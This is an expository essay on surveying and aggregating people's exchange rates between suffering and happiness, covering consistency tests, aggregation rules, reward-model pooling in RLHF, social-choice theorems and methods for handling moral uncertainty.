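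Many people chose a compromise. Their judgements also satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a standard test of whether someone's choices could all come from a single way of ranking the options. To see how the test works, suppose a board member of the charitable fund from the first section divides its money between patients and concert-goers under two different budgets.

| | What the budget allows | Her choice | What she could have had instead |
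|---|---|---|---|
| First budget | 40 patients, or 60 concert-goers, or a mixture | 4 patients and 54 concert-goers | 16 patients and 36 concert-goers |
| Second budget | 20 patients, or 90 concert-goers, or a mixture | 16 patients and 18 concert-goers | 4 patients and 72 concert-goers |

Under the first budget, she turned down an option better than the one she chose under the second (the same number of patients and twice as many concert-goers). Under the second budget, she turned down an option better than the one she chose under the first. If she thinks it is good to help more people of either kind, no exchange rate can explain both choices. She treated more patients under the budget where treating each one meant giving up three times as many concert places.

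The result is encouraging, although some people pass the test without weighing anything. Someone who always treats as many patients as possible, or who never treats any, will never contradict herself. Consistency is therefore more impressive in people who compromise.

Guzmán and colleagues tested their theory against that of the psychologist Joshua Greene, who objected that his theory does allow for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that it cannot explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice, and say Greene does not dispute this. The two sides disagree about how the mind reaches these judgements, which matters less for a survey than whether the judgements are consistent with one another.

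Coherence also doesn't rule out the wavering seen in the kidney studies. A person's answers could fit a rate of 2 perfectly one week and a rate of 4 perfectly the next. The war dilemma involves trading lives for lives, so trades between pain and pleasure need their own test, such as asking people to divide budgets like those in the table.

### One respondent with several priorities

Some people waver because they care about more than one thing. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities for how a decision rule should work. A decision rule might be a fund's policy for all the grants it will ever make. Each priority has a weight and its own standard for ranking whole rules, and the weights add up to 1.

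When the person compares two options, some priorities favour the first and others the second. The model multiplies the strength of each priority's preference by its weight, and adds up the two sides separately. If *A* is the total for the first option and *B* the total for the second, the person is

- **indifferent** if *A* + *B* is below some threshold, because little is at stake;
- **conflicted** if a lot is at stake but the difference between *A* and *B* is less than a certain fraction of *A* + *B*;
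- **decided** otherwise.

A hypothetical respondent is torn between relieving the worst pain (weight 0.6) and creating as much happiness as possible (weight 0.4). The table gives invented totals for three choices, with the threshold and the fraction both set at 0.25. The last column shows how often she would choose relief if she had to pick one and answered according to a Bradley–Terry model.

| Choice | Total for relief | Total for happiness | Her state of mind | Chooses relief if forced |
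|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat ten people in agony, or give a thousand people concerts | 0.42 | 0.40 | Conflicted | 55% |
| Treat ten people in agony, or give twenty people concerts | 0.42 | 0.04 | Decided on relief | 98% |
| Soothe one person's itch, or give another a slightly better biscuit | 0.03 | 0.02 | Indifferent | 52% |

Her forced answers to the first and third questions look almost the same, although she might agonise over the first and not care about the third. A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two questions because it uses only the difference between the totals. Flanigan and Si prove that such models are a special case of theirs in which nobody is undecided and each priority's verdict on one case doesn't depend on what happens in other cases.

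That second assumption often fails. Suppose a fund will make two grants, each to either Ann or Ben, and a respondent mainly wants them to get one each. This priority doesn't settle who should get the first grant, because that depends on who will get the second. Suppose she gives this priority 90% of the weight and gives the other 10% to helping Ann, who is her cousin. She will then choose Ann every time, and the fitted model will recommend giving Ann both grants. By her own weights, that policy is worth 0.10, whereas one grant each is worth 0.95.

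Flanigan and Si prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal a priority that is balanced like this, however many the respondent answers. A less balanced priority does affect the answers, but a standard model estimates it wrongly. If the respondent wanted Ann to have 55% of the money and Ben 45%, she would slightly favour Ann in each comparison, and the model would again allocate all the money to Ann.

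Some views about suffering are of this kind. If the total value of happiness has a limit, whether another concert is worth more than a painkiller depends on how much happiness there already is. Someone may also want a fund to spend at least a third of its money on the people who suffer most, without minding which grants do so. To detect such views, a survey has to describe what else is happening or ask about a whole budget. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in their own words, then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They also point out that priorities about the whole rule can produce cycles, so a respondent whose answers go in a circle may still have a sensible view.

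### Letting people say they cannot decide

Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study and found that 18 people showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard. Eight showed such signs on at least two of their three questions.

To see what happens when such people have to choose anyway, the researchers simulated people with five priorities, using 40 random sets of weights. A program asked them pairwise questions and estimated their weights, assuming their answers followed a Bradley–Terry model. When the simulated people were conflicted or indifferent, they followed one of three habits. The table shows the share of the value at stake that the program's later decisions lost.

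| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the option most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are small on average, but not in the worst cases. The estimated weights were also wrong by 14–24% of the largest possible error, which matters more here because an exchange rate is itself a kind of weight. If the respondent always chooses relief when she is torn between relief and happiness, her estimated rate will be too high. In the simulation, this habit added an average of 0.13 to the weight of the most important priority.

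Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights fell below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for simulated people who always chose an option and answered exactly as a Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers.

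An undecided answer is useful because it sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rate. Suppose a respondent is undecided whenever neither side is more than 5/3 times as strong as the other, which is what a fraction of 0.25 implies. If three happy months balance a painful month for her, she will be undecided about any offer between 1.8 and 5 months. If she accepts an offer of six, the researcher learns only that her balance point is probably below six. If she is undecided about four, her balance point must lie between 2.4 and about 6.7.

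Real people may be less helpful than the simulated ones, who reported their state accurately apart from some random noise, because some real people will click "cannot decide" to save effort. The program chose its questions by active learning, and the benefit might be smaller with random questions. When indecision was most widespread, the simulated people who always chose did better. Separate answers for "equal" and "cannot decide" hardly sped up learning, so the main reason to offer both is to record what people think.

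### Judging experiences one has never had

A respondent can pass all these tests without knowing what the experiences she is comparing are like. Most people have never had a cluster headache or been tortured, and many may never have felt anything close to the greatest happiness. Their answers may be stable and coherent because they imagine these experiences wrongly in the same way each time.

Health surveys provide some evidence that people without a condition seem to judge it only by the description they are given and miss whatever the description leaves out. For example, the disability weight for complete hearing loss rose sharply once the description mentioned trouble communicating, which anyone who had lived with deafness would already have known about.

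Asking only people who have had an experience may not give the right weight for it. Suppose that people who have been deaf for years give deafness a weight of 0.05, and hearing people give it 0.20. The deaf respondents may know that deafness is less bad than it looks. But they may also have adapted so well that they have forgotten how bad the first years were, or have lowered their idea of a good life. The gap alone doesn't show which group is right, and the right weight may be different for someone who has just lost their hearing.

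Memory is a further problem, particularly for extreme pain. The charity Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) ran an online pilot survey of people's own suffering from September 2024 to March 2025. OPIS's *How to quantify global human suffering?* reports the answers of 485 people, who rated how they felt at that moment from 0 to 10, picked up to three conditions that had caused some of their worst suffering, and estimated how long they had spent at different levels of suffering over a year.

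The 45 people who gave usable answers about cluster headaches reported an average of 112 days a year at 9 or 10 out of 10. OPIS compared this with a rough calculation that gives an average of about 17 days. The calculation assumes that patients without effective treatment have three hours of severe attacks a day, some for three months of the year and some all year round. OPIS concludes that people probably overstated the time severalfold, partly by counting whole periods as extreme when only the peaks were. The comparison is imperfect because the calculation leaves out the dread between attacks.

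Asking people to rate their suffering as it happens may miss the worst of it, because someone in the middle of a cluster headache attack is unlikely to be filling in an online form. Only one of the 485 respondents rated their current physical pain as 10, and that person did not have cluster headaches. Ratings from memory, however, may exaggerate how long the worst suffering lasts.

The pilot also suggests that outsiders could misjudge which experiences are worst. None of the 160 people who had suffered burns picked them as one of their worst sources of suffering, while 79 of the 302 who had experienced depression picked depression. But OPIS recruited partly through patient support groups, and its respondents were less satisfied with their lives than people in rich countries usually are (4.8 out of 10, against 6.7). The pilot also had no comparison group of people without the conditions, so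 it cannot show how far outsiders' judgements differ from those of people who have had them.

One partial solution is to ask people who have had two experiences which was worse. Someone who has had both kidney stones and cluster headaches can compare them without deciding what a 10 means on a pain scale. OPIS cites a study in which cluster headache patients rated childbirth, migraines and kidney stones as substantially less painful than cluster headaches. The ideal judge of an exchange rate between suffering and happiness would know both terrible pain and great happiness well, but even her answer could depend on how recent the pain was. The best a survey can do is ask people with different experiences, record how long ago they had them, and report each group's answers separately.

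### A checklist for any such survey

- Repeat some of the questions one or two weeks later with the options swapped, and compare each person's rate on the two occasions.
- When someone's rate has changed a lot, show them both answers and ask which they stand by and why.
- Include some complete sets of three comparisons, and repeat any that form a cycle.
- Change the amounts of pain and happiness at least tenfold, and check that the answers change too.
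- Ask some people how much happiness makes up for a pain, and others how much pain cancels out a happiness.
- Offer "equal" and "cannot decide" as answers, and keep them in the analysis.
- Ask people to divide at least one whole budget as well as to choose between single cases.
- Put the same questions to people who have had the experience and people who have not, and publish both results.

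## Combining the answers of different people

Suppose the charitable fund's board has five members, who have all answered carefully and passed every check. Alice and Bob have an exchange rate of 1, Carol 2, and Dan 10. Erin says that no amount of happiness would make up for the suffering in question. The board must still choose between the treatment, which removes 200 units of suffering, and the concerts, which add 500 units of happiness.

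We can write each member's view as *w*, 1/*w* or *w*/(1 + *w*). Someone with a rate of *w* values a unit of happiness at 1/*w* units of suffering. If happiness and suffering are equally intense, they think a world breaks even when a share *w*/(1 + *w*) of its people are happy and the rest are suffering.

| | Exchange rate | Share who must be happy | Value of happiness, in units of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
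| Alice | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Carol | 2 | 66.7% | 0.5 |
| Dan | 10 | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| Erin | No amount | 100% | 0 |

The board could take the median, or average any one of the three columns. Each method gives a different rate for the group, and the rate determines how many units of happiness the treatment is worth.

| Method | Group's rate | Value of the treatment | What the fund pays for |
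|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 400 | Concerts |
| Average of the rates | Infinite | More than any happiness | Treatment |
| Average of the happy shares (71.5%) | 2.51 | 502 | Treatment |
| Average value of happiness (0.52) | 1.92 | 385 | Concerts |

Nobody has changed their mind, but the method decides who gets the money.

### Averages, medians and votes

Averaging the rates makes sense for compensation. If each member had to suffer one unit, the fund would need 14 units of happiness to compensate the first four by their own standards, but no amount would compensate Erin, so she has a veto. As with the slider, any finite number entered for her would largely determine the average.

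Averaging the value of happiness means assuming that a unit of suffering matters equally to all five members, then taking the mean of what they think a unit of happiness is worth. Including Erin's zero raises the group's rate from 1.5 to 1.9. Dan's 0.1 is close to zero, so this method gives nearly the same result for someone who wants ten units of happiness per unit of suffering as for someone who would refuse any trade.

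Averaging the happy shares is like giving each member one point to divide between suffering and happiness. Alice splits hers evenly. Erin puts all of hers on suffering, and including her raises the group's rate from 1.8 to 2.5. This method treats people who give more weight to suffering the same as people who give more weight to happiness. But it counts Erin almost like someone with a rate of a million, and the group will accept trades that she thinks nothing could justify.

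The median is 2 whichever column the board uses, because the middle share (66.7%) and the middle value of happiness (0.5) both correspond to 2. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton defended the median as democratic, because a majority considers any other value too high or too low. According to *Statistical Investigations*, an account of his work, he complained that the average gives "cranks" voting power "in proportion to their crankiness". *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* reports that in 1907 he gave the example of a jury setting damages, where one juror who wants an enormous award can pull up the average.

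Galton also found that the middle guess in a competition to guess the weight of an ox was 1,207 pounds, when the true weight was 1,198. An exchange rate can't be measured to check people's answers, so only his democratic argument helps here. But Erin is not a crank, and the median would be the same if she had said 3. If three members had a rate of 1 and the other two agreed with Erin, the median would be 1 and the views of those two would have no effect.

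Majority voting also leads to the median rate of 2. If the board starts at a rate of 1 and votes on raising it to 2, Carol, Dan and Erin win by three votes to two. A proposal to raise it further to 10 fails because only Dan and Erin support it. If the board starts at 10 instead, Alice, Bob and Carol vote to lower it to 2, and Carol, Dan and Erin then vote against lowering it to 1. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the median wins such votes whenever everyone likes a rate less the further it is from their own, in either direction.

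But Erin might think that a fund willing to trade torture for happiness should not pretend to give suffering special weight, and so prefer a rate of 1 to any other finite rate. She would then vote with Alice and Bob, and the board would settle on 1. Votes also become unstable if the board decides on a package of rates, such as one for torture and another for depression. Usually no package beats all the others, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can influence the result.

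The board could also require more than a bare majority. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes quantile rules, which order the answers from lowest to highest and pick the one at a fixed position. Three of the five members accept every trade the fund makes at a rate of 2, and four do at Dan's rate of 10. A board that wants broad agreement before it accepts suffering in return for other people's happiness might choose 10, and one that wants unanimity would have to adopt Erin's view.

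Averages are also easier to manipulate than medians. If Dan pretended to agree with Erin, he would raise the group's rate from 2.51 to 2.75 under the average of happy shares, but the median would stay at 2. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a paper on building public moral judgements into machines, cites earlier work that recommends median-based rules for this reason.

### Pooling choices in one model

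A researcher who fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices also combines their views, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose 100 people each answer all three pairwise questions about three projects: great happiness for some people, pain relief for others, and a mixed programme that provides a little of both. Sixty people rank great happiness first, pain relief second and the mixed programme last. The other 40 rank pain relief first, the mixed programme second and great happiness last.

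| | Wins against great happiness | Wins against pain relief | Wins against the mixed programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great happiness | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Pain relief | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Mixed programme | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

Great happiness beats each of the other projects by 60 votes to 40, but pain relief gets the highest fitted score. With great happiness set at 0, pain relief scores 0.31 and the mixed programme scores −1.24. The model predicts that 58% of people would choose pain relief over great happiness, but only 40% did.

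This happens because the best-fitting scores make each project's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, the project with the most wins has the highest score. These win totals are Borda counts, from a voting method that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count when the pairs are evenly sampled and the scores can take any value.

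The result depends on which options the researcher includes. Without the mixed programme, great happiness wins by 60 to 40, even though the mixed programme could not have come first. Adding a slightly shorter version of great happiness, which everyone ranks just below the original, also reverses the result, giving great happiness 220 wins and pain relief 180. In a survey with many similar pleasures and few pains, the best of those pleasures could therefore win for no good reason.

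The Borda count has some merit here. Nobody ranks pain relief last, while 40 people rank great happiness last, and putting another project between the two may be a sign that they feel strongly. But the number of projects in between also depends on which ones the researcher listed.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 people who want great happiness pretended to prefer the mixed programme to pain relief, pain relief would fall to 80 wins and great happiness would come first with 120.

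### Hidden context and broken agreements

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score responses, and developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model usually has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

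They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

More data would not fix this. Suppose the 60 people in the earlier example prefer great happiness by only 1 unit each, while the 40 prefer pain relief by 10 units each. Pain relief then does more good in total by the respondents' own values. If the strengths are reversed, great happiness does more good. The choices are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons like these.

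The pooled order does match the order of the averages if people's opinions vary independently and by the same amount for every option. That condition seems unlikely to hold for a survey that includes both headaches and torture. Pooling also tends to underweight extreme values, because a choice does not show how much worse someone thinks the rejected option is.

Pooling can even override a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score each option by adding up its features with fixed weights, which lets them score options nobody has compared. They tested these models against two requirements: if everyone prefers one option to another, the model should rank the first one higher, and if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the model should produce that ranking. The Borda example already breaks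 the majority requirement, and these models can break both.

Here is an example adapted from theirs, with invented projects.

| Project | People added to the world | Units of pain relieved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 |
| B | 200 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

Sixty people value an extra person as much as a unit of relief, and rank the projects A, B, C. The other 40 worry about overpopulation and care only a little about relief, so they rank them C, B, A. Since the two rankings are opposites, the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Going from C to B adds 100 people and 100 units of relief, while going from B to A adds 100 people and no relief. These steps can change the score equally only if relief has zero weight.

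Adding a near-copy of each project hardly changes the fit. The copy of C adds 99 people and relieves 2 units of pain. The 60 prefer it to C because the extra relief matters more to them than the smaller number of people added, and the 40 prefer it because it adds fewer people. The model still ranks the copy below C, because it gives almost no weight to anything but the number of people.

Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that meets both requirements, but it does not use the usual method of fitting scores to choices. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, looked for solutions that keep that method. More flexible scoring formulas, including simple neural networks of any fixed width, did not solve the problem. Changing the questions helped. If the comparisons cover every possible trade-off between features evenly, and the differences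 between options are equally large, a model with fixed weights respects unanimous preferences again, although it can still go against the majority.

Active learning makes some comparisons much more common than others, so neither the Borda result nor this guarantee applies directly. This is another reason to be careful with it.

### One question per person or two

Surveys can reach many people cheaply by asking each person one question, but this hides how far people disagree. Suppose half of respondents would accept an hour of pain in return for five hours of joy, and half would accept a week of depression in return for five weeks of joy. The same people might accept both trades, forming two camps. Or the answers might be unrelated, so that a quarter of people accept both, a quarter accept neither and the rest accept one. If each person answers only one question, the results are 50–50 either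 way, but asking everyone both questions would show which is true.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume that each person values options by adding up known features with personal weights. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights but not their spread. Two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to find the whole distribution of weights. A single question asking whether someone *strongly* prefers an option is also enough in principle, for almost any definition of "strongly".

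Two questions per person are practical for measuring the spread of opinion, because the number of people required grows only a little faster than the number of features. Finer details of the distribution, such as whether opinion is lopsided, require many more people. The number that guarantees an accurate answer about lopsidedness grows with about the eleventh power of the number of features if each person answers two questions, but with about the square if each answers three.

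Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that finding an average is impossible in general. Ge and colleagues can find one because they scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, which assumes that nobody cares more than anyone else about everything at once. This is another way of averaging, and for the five board members it would give a rate of about 2.2. Ge and colleagues also assume that researchers can write a question for any trade-off between features. Their result does not cover many lexical views, which do not fit fixed weights of this kind.

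### Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that some of these problems are unavoidable. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can do all of the following:

- accept any rankings people might have;
- rank one option above another whenever everyone does;
- rank two options only by how people rank those two;
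- avoid giving one person's ranking total control.

In the example with the mixed programme, the Borda count breaks the third condition. Arrow's theorem does not imply that all rules are equally bad or that combining people's views is hopeless. The median avoids the problem because it only has to handle the rankings of people who prefer rates closer to their own, rather than every possible set of rankings. Researchers can also avoid it by taking into account how strongly people feel, but then they have to decide whether one person's strong feeling equals another's.

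The economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. Suppose that each person's choices between gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that the group's choices do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values. This supports adding up people's views, as the board does when it averages them.

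But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each member gets. Averaging the rates treats a unit of happiness as equally valuable to all five members, averaging the value of happiness does the same for a unit of suffering, and averaging the happy shares gives everyone the same total to divide between the two. All three are weighted sums, and so is the median, with all the weight on Carol. The board therefore needs another reason to prefer one of these methods.

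Erin's view may not fit into the sum. If she gives happiness no value, she can be included with a zero for happiness. But if she values happiness and would still refuse a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture however much happiness she was offered in return, she violates one of the axioms, and no finite number represents her view.

### One number or several

A formula like Beyond Singularity's needs one rate, but most decisions do not. The concerts and the treatment are equally good at a rate of 2.5. Three of the five members have lower rates and two have higher ones, so the board can see which option each member favours without calculating a group rate. Someone planning another project can use the same answers. If the project would add 20 units of happiness for each unit of suffering it causes, only Erin objects.

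A single number can also hide a split among respondents, as the averages in the study by Caviola and colleagues may have done. If half of the respondents have a rate of 1 and half a rate of 9, reporting both groups is much more informative than reporting an average.

Researchers should be cautious about concluding that respondents fall into camps, because clustering software will divide them into as many groups as the researcher specifies, even if their rates are spread smoothly from 1 to 20. Researchers can check the groups by splitting the sample at random and seeing whether the same ones appear in both halves. Publishing the full distribution as well lets readers judge for themselves.

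Reward models can give a range too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. They used a dataset in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labelling which criterion each judgement used. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts. With one of the new models, scoring each answer by the bottom end of its range reduced this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness (66% instead of 68%).

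Judging options by the bottom of their range favours those that nobody strongly dislikes. This is sensible when a few people may have noticed a real danger. Used as a general rule for trading suffering against happiness, it would move the result towards Erin's answers, so a researcher who uses it should say so.

### Who gets asked

All these methods take the respondents as given. The anonymous evaluator whom Reinstein quotes suggests repeating one of Caviola and colleagues' American experiments in countries around the world and checking whether the answers vary with living conditions. If they do, a worldwide figure will depend on how many people from each country take part, and it may change as countries become richer.

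Researchers can correct for some imbalances by giving more weight to groups with too few respondents. This does little for small groups whose experience matters a great deal. Suppose 2% of people have survived extreme pain, and all of them say that no happiness could make up for it. A representative sample of 1,000 includes 20 of them, and leaving them out would barely change the median. Giving them more influence than their share of the population might be right, since they know what the pain is like, but that is a moral decision, not a statistical correction. The same problem arises for moral theories with few followers, so it makes sense to combine theories separately.

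Animals, infants and people who are not yet born cannot answer. This matters less if the rate is meant to be a moral judgement, because respondents can judge fairly without including those affected, just as a jury can without including the victim. It matters more if the rate is meant to reflect how those affected would trade their own suffering for their own happiness, because adult humans are then the wrong individuals to survey about a hen or a baby.

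Even a well-chosen group of respondents needs evidence about the animals it is judging. An animal's behaviour can show what it will put up with to reach food or company, which is some evidence of how strong its pains and pleasures are, but not of how much suffering should count. Adults who answer on behalf of a hen may imagine themselves in a cage, with human boredom and fears about the future. A researcher could give half the respondents a description of how hens behave in pain and at ease, and compare their answers with those of the other half.

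If animals were given imaginary votes, one each, the world's 20 billion or so chickens would easily outvote humanity. Giving chickens a smaller share of the vote would require a judgement about their moral weight, which needs its own justification.

Future people will eventually be able to answer, but by then many decisions that affect them will be irreversible. Some of those decisions also determine who will exist, so there is no fixed group whose answers we could predict. Repeating the survey every few years would at least show which way opinion is moving.

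## Combining different moral theories

The fund's board could settle its disagreement by a vote, but the winning rate could still be wrong. A member may herself be unsure which rate is right. She might think the symmetric view is probably correct, see some merit in the negative-leaning view, and be unable to dismiss the idea that only suffering counts. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Most of their methods for handling it start from her credence in each view, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely she thinks the view is to be right. Her credence need not depend on how many people hold the view.

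### Plausibility or popularity

Popular views can be badly wrong. If nearly everyone in a society approves of slavery, weighting views by their popularity would favor slavery. Many people have also never thought about whether happiness could make up for torture, so the share who hold a threshold view is poor evidence of how strong the arguments for it are.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, see no good reason not to use credences for moral questions, since people sensibly use them for other questions with a fixed answer. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

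The drawback is that somebody has to choose the credences. If the researcher chooses them, her opinions replace those of thousands of respondents, and another careful researcher might choose very different numbers. People affected by a public decision can reasonably ask why a stranger's credences should govern it. *Moral uncertainty and public justification* contrasts work on moral uncertainty, which starts from a person's own doubts, with public reason liberalism, a school of political philosophy that starts from the fact that others who reason in good faith will disagree with her. A private donor can probably rely on her own credences, but a government has more reason to count how many people hold each view.

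The board member should take a view more seriously if many thoughtful people have reached it independently, so credences and popularity are somewhat related. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, doubt that credences matter here. They think what someone ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, however unsure she is. That may be correct, but it doesn't help the board member decide.

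### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Suppose the fund now has to choose between three programmes. Programme X prevents 10 units of suffering, Y adds 30 units of happiness, and Z prevents 6 units of suffering and adds 15 of happiness. The board member has a credence of 0.5 in the symmetric view, 0.3 in a negative-leaning view with a rate of 10, and 0.2 in the view that only suffering counts.

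The simplest rule is to follow the view with the highest credence, which here means choosing Y. But suppose she realises that the symmetric view has two versions, which define a unit of happiness slightly differently, and gives each a credence of 0.25. The negative-leaning view now has the highest credence, so following the rule means choosing X, even though she still thinks Y has a 50% chance of being best.

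The rule can never choose Z either, because no view ranks it first. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which such an option is clearly the sensible one. Susan thinks there is a 50% chance that a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One of her options is fine if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, and the reverse is true of another. A third is slightly wrong either way. She should choose the third, even though she is certain that it isn't the best.

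They recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence:

expected choiceworthiness of *A* = Σ (credence in theory *i*) × (choiceworthiness of *A* on theory *i*)

Combining moral theories requires a common unit, which the theories themselves don't supply. A rate of 10 could mean that suffering matters ten times as much as on the symmetric view, or that happiness matters a tenth as much. Someone certain of the negative-leaning view would make the same choices under either description.

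| View | Credence | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 21 |
| Negative-leaning, if a unit of happiness counts 1 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Negative-leaning, if a unit of suffering counts 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Suffering only | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If a unit of happiness counts as 1 on the negative-leaning view, the expected choiceworthiness of X is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 37. The next table shows the other totals, including those found by rescaling each theory's values so that its worst programme scores 0 and its best scores 1.

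| Common unit | X | Y | Z | Best | Combined exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness counts 1 on the negative-leaning view | 37 | 24 | 34.2 | X | 4.6 |
| Suffering counts 1 on the negative-leaning view | 10 | 15.9 | 13.95 | Y | 1.9 |
| Each theory runs from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | Z | 3.0 |

Each rate in the last column is the total amount a unit of suffering counts across the three views, divided by the total for a unit of happiness. In the top row, a unit of suffering counts 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.7 and a unit of happiness counts 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, so the rate is 3.7/0.8, or about 4.6. Y is best when the rate is below 2.5, Z when it is between 2.5 and 3.75, and X when it is above 3.75.

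All three rows use the same moral views and credences, so the choice of a common unit determines the exchange rate that the survey was supposed to find. Adding respondents would not solve this, even if it allowed every view and credence to be measured exactly.

Two theories' units can be matched using a case on which the theories agree, but MacAskill and colleagues show that different cases can give different units. Their example compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are the same age, both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one. If they are both 16, saving one is worth 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian view, so one prioritarian unit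 equals 9 utilitarian ones. If they are both 64, saving one is worth 9 and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

### Giving each theory an equal say

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed stretching all theories to the same range, as in the bottom row of the table. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide options into just "fine" and "terrible". They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist view that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony to saving 10 billion lives. If both theories have the same range across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the absolutist view as agony for 10 billion people is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then refuse to save her family by lying to a murderer at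 her door, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

They prefer variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same spread instead of the same range. For each theory, we subtract the average value of the options and divide by the standard deviation. An absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other, so equalising the spread shrinks its range relative to those of other theories.

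A geometric argument supports this method. If we treat a theory's values for three programmes as coordinates, the theory becomes a point in space. Theories that value all three programmes equally lie on a straight line, and they can't influence the decision. The further a theory is from that line, the more influence it has, and its distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its values. Equal standard deviations therefore give theories with the same credence equal influence.

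In the example, the standard deviations are about 8.2 for the symmetric view, 2.9 for the negative-leaning view (where suffering has a weight of 1) and 4.1 for the suffering-only view. The totals are −0.08 for X, −0.07 for Y and 0.14 for Z, so Z ranks first. If happiness had a weight of 1 on the negative-leaning view instead, that view's values and standard deviation would be ten times as large, and the result would be the same.

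But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds the option of closing the city's parks, which would destroy 200 units of happiness without causing any suffering. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the spread greatly on the symmetric view and only a little on the suffering-only view. The differences between X, Y and Z then count for much less on the symmetric view, so the combined rate rises from about 3 to about 10, and X wins. Lockhart's method has the same problem. Including every conceivable option would avoid the problem, but nobody can list them all.

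Splitting an option in two also changes a theory's variance. MacAskill and colleagues give an example of two theories that each have a variance of 54 across four options. When the decision-maker counts one option as two nearly identical ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. They solve this by giving each half of the split option half the weight. This works if everyone agrees on what counts as one option.

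Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes giving every theory the same number of points to share among the options. With 100 points, an option gets

points = 100 × (its value on the theory) ÷ (the total value of all options on the theory)

The symmetric view gives about 16 points to X, 49 to Y and 34 to Z. The negative-leaning view gives them about 49, 15 and 37, and the suffering-only view gives them 62.5, 0 and 37.5. The averages, weighted by credence in each view, are 35.7 for Z, 35.3 for X and 29.0 for Y.

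Leicht's method allows for differences in how much is at stake under each theory. He compares a world of a trillion people who each have 100 units of wellbeing with a world of a hundred people who each have 101. The two worlds get almost equal points if we judge them by average wellbeing, but the larger world gets nearly all the points if we judge them by total wellbeing. Even a 1% credence in the total view would therefore be enough to favour the larger world. That seems right if much more is at stake on the total view, but a supporter of the average view could fairly object that the two views don't get an equal say.

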